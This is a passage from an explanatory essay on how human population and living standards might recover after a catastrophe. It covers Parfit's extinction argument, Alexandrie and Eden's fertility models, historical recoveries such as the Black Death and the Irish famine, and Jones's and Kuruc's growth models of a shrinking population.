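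If women have an average of 1.5 children, the pandemic lowers the population to the level it would otherwise have reached 62 years later. With the high-fertility minority, the population still returns to 10 billion, but after about 310 years instead of 250.

### Comparing extinction with smaller disasters

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two is greater than the difference between the 99% catastrophe and no catastrophe, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. His argument assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually recover. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, examine whether economists' population models support that assumption.

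They compare disasters by a long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction scores 1, since it takes 100% of both. Let q be the amount by which one more dollar lowers the probability of a disaster, u the share of present lives it would take and w the share of all lives. If governments care only about people alive now and spend their money well, q × u is the same for every disaster. Call it λ. A donor who also cares about future people then gains

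q × w = λ × (w/u)

per dollar, so the donor should choose the disaster with the highest ratio w/u. If humanity lasts 10,000 years, the pandemic above has a ratio of about 0.014 on the logistic curve and 1 if fertility ignores population size.

Alexandrie and Eden consider three models of fertility. In the Malthusian model, the population grows back to its limit, so the ratio is below 1 for any disaster short of extinction, as Parfit's argument requires. If social norms determine family size, the loss is permanent and the ratio is 1 for a disaster of any size.

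The third is the Barro–Becker model, in which parents weigh having children against their own consumption. Halving the workforce leaves each survivor with twice as many machines, which raises wages by about 26% if capital's share of output is a third. Parents can then afford more children, but each hour of childcare costs them more in lost pay. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden find that the population partly recovers if the disaster kills less than 13% of people. Above that, the lost pay outweighs the higher income, and the population keeps falling after the disaster.

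The ratio of long-run to initial population loss is highest for a disaster that kills about 35% of people. A summary of the 2025 book version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, gives a ratio of just under 2.4, so the population would end up more than 80% smaller. After a pandemic that killed half of humanity, the population would settle below 5 billion. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into these numbers. The direction of the effect is plausible, since economists have linked higher wages for American women to smaller families, but the 13% threshold depends on parameters that nobody has measured after a disaster of this size.

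Recovery also depends on what else the disaster destroys. If a nuclear war kills half of all people and destroys half of all machines and buildings, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages don't change, so in the Barro–Becker model fertility doesn't change either, and the population stays at half of what it would otherwise have been. In the Malthusian model, the population would still recover if the land survived. Alexandrie notes in a summary of the work that none of the three models implies recovery if natural resources shrink in the same proportion as people and capital.

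Alexandrie and Eden apply this to saving a life with bed nets against malaria, which costs about $5,000. Giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the population is then permanently larger by one part in 8 billion, and 10^24 people are still to be born, each $100 spent adds about 275 billion future lives. That is more than 1,000 times an earlier estimate for spending on biosecurity. They don't take the figure literally, because it requires the Barro–Becker model to hold indefinitely.

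The estimate has a further problem. With a constant population of 10 billion and lifespans of 80 years, it would take 8 million billion years for 10^24 people to be born, and the Earth may stay habitable for only another billion or so. The estimate therefore assumes far larger populations, presumably spread across space. Populations that large would probably be close to the limits of their resources, and in that case saving one life today would make no difference to the eventual total.

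The summary's author also objects that the disasters are hard to separate in practice. A dollar spent on pandemic preparedness lowers the risk of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics together, so spending can't target a 35% disaster alone.

### Will selection restore the limit?

Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that selection for higher fertility could bring back Malthusian conditions, and cite Arenberg and his colleagues' argument that it need not. Their critics think selection matters much more. Like Hanson, they expect it to return a population to its limit over hundreds of generations unless something holds down births everywhere. On this view, models fitted to a few decades of family decisions provide little evidence about the next 100,000 years.

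Humanity may not last that long. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of surviving for 100,000 years is 0.004%. But selection could work much faster, as in the table's last row.

Suppose a disaster halves the population for T years, after which it recovers completely. With the same 1% risk, the long-term value ratio is 1 − 0.99^(T/100). That is 0.03 if recovery takes 300 years, 0.6 if it takes 300 generations (9,000 years) and almost exactly 1 if it takes 100,000 years. Selection therefore supports Parfit's argument if it restores the population within a few centuries, but supports it much less if that takes hundreds of generations. The speed of selection depends mainly on how many children stay in high-fertility groups, which is the hardest thing to predict.

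### What history shows

The best-known recovery came after the Black Death. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reports that the plague killed 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, and that cities on average regained their earlier size within two centuries. That takes growth of only 0.26% a year. Recovery was uneven, and good farmland and trade networks helped. In an earlier version of the paper, Jedwab and colleagues said the pattern fitted a Malthusian model in which people return to the places with the most land and other fixed resources.

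Cities can refill with people from the countryside, so their recovery is weaker evidence that Europe as a whole recovered. England's population grew back, and farm wages halved as it grew. But Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama conclude in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2022) that the rise in incomes lasted in some parts of Europe, so population growth evidently didn't absorb all the gains there.

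Ireland is a counterexample, with fewer people today than before the potato famine. The island had about 8.2 million people in 1841 and has only a little over 7 million now. The famine killed about a million and drove at least as many abroad. The survivors had more land each, but they could also leave for countries where wages were higher, and many of those who stayed married late or not at all. The world as a whole cannot lose people to emigration for a century, as a country can.

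These societies had not gone through the demographic transition. Married women commonly had five or more births, but late marriage and child deaths kept the population from growing fast. When land became plentiful, couples could marry earlier and feed more of their children. Today most couples choose to stop after one or two, and people in richer countries have fewer children. China's great famine came early in its transition, and births fell sharply and then surged. The surge did not bring a lasting return to larger families, because fertility dropped from nearly six children per woman to under three in the 1970s.

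No earlier recovery began from fertility as low as today's. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), write that humanity is probably below replacement fertility for the first time, something even wars and pandemics never caused. They estimated a long-run fertility trend for each of 236 countries and territories. The trend was downward in 219, and none was levelling off.

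A severe enough catastrophe might reverse the demographic transition. Without clinics, schools and pensions, parents might have less control over births and depend more on their children. If women had five births each and half the children died young, the population would grow by about a quarter each generation and double in about 93 years. But survivors would still know about contraception and hygiene, and many would still want small families. If they rebuilt quickly, fertility would probably fall again before the population had fully recovered.

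### What fewer people would mean for ideas

A smaller population also has fewer people to make discoveries, the feedback that Kremer used to explain accelerating growth. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens to living standards if the population keeps shrinking. In his simplest model, each person adds to knowledge, so the growth rate of income is proportional to the population. If the population shrinks by a fraction η each year and income is now growing at a rate g, income approaches a ceiling:

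y* = y₀ × e^(g/η)

With both rates at 1%, the ceiling is 2.7 times today's income. If new ideas also become harder to find, as the evidence suggests, it is only 1.6 to 1.9 times. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

If the population kept shrinking after a catastrophe, the loss would lower the ceiling on income. Halving the population halves g, so in the simplest model the ceiling falls from 2.7 to 1.6 times today's income. But a population that stays constant after the disaster keeps producing ideas, even if it is small. In Jones's models, its income grows more slowly but has no ceiling. A one-off loss is therefore not enough to cause stagnation unless the population keeps shrinking.

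Jones also finds that society can wait too long to raise fertility. In his main example, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year and productivity initially grows by 2% a year. If people start having more children early enough, population and income can both grow indefinitely. Once productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year, extra children would add too few ideas to justify raising them, and even the best policy leads to an empty planet.

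With his parameters, that point arrives after about 260 years, when the population has fallen by 73%. A catastrophe that halved the population at the start would make it arrive only about 15 years sooner. The same catastrophe 180 years later would cut productivity growth by 40% and push society past the point immediately.

Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, uses almost the same equations to argue that a smaller population need not make anyone poorer. Suppose a cure for cancer takes a trillion years of human life to discover. Ten billion people would find it in 100 years and 5 billion in 200, but in both cases people would live a total of a trillion years without it. A smaller population slows progress, but the technology each person has depends on their place in the order of births.

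The two arguments are compatible. A population of ten billion that shrinks by 1% a year will live only a trillion more person-years, so it will never make a discovery that requires more than that. A catastrophe that halved the population would reduce the total to 500 billion. For Kuruc, the loss is the people who never live, who would also have been the richest. If the population instead regrew along a logistic curve, the world would lose 69 years' worth of life, which would delay later discoveries by 69 years.

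Kuruc considers ways population size could still affect each person. If researchers alive at the same time duplicate one another's work, a smaller population is better for each person because less effort is wasted. If people forget knowledge, a larger population is better because more people benefit from an idea before it is lost. He thinks the loss of knowledge is unlikely to outweigh duplication. The source of danger also matters. An asteroid arrives on the same date whatever the population, so a smaller population achieves less before it strikes. In an earlier draft, *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History* (2024), Kuruc points out that if the danger comes from a technology people invent, a smaller population delays the danger as well as progress.

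Recent evidence from individual countries gives more reason for optimism than Jones's model. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, find that places with lower birth rates had more labour-saving patents and faster productivity growth, which they attribute to firms replacing scarce young workers. Using deaths in the Second World War, they conclude that these gains came from having fewer young people rather than a smaller population. This is good evidence that a country can prosper as births fall, but weaker evidence that a shrinking world could, because a country with fewer inventors can still use ideas from abroad. Jones accepts that artificial intelligence might keep ideas coming as the population shrinks, and that selection might eventually favour high-fertility groups.

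He leaves out the possibility that survivors lose knowledge, which would make living standards fall instead of levelling off. Kremer noted that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years of isolation, and that the few people on nearby Flinders Island died out. Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, worry that a long decline could leave humanity too small to survive a disaster that a larger population would withstand. If the whole world had the American fertility rate of 2020, about 20 million babies would be born in 2350, compared with about 140 million in 2022.
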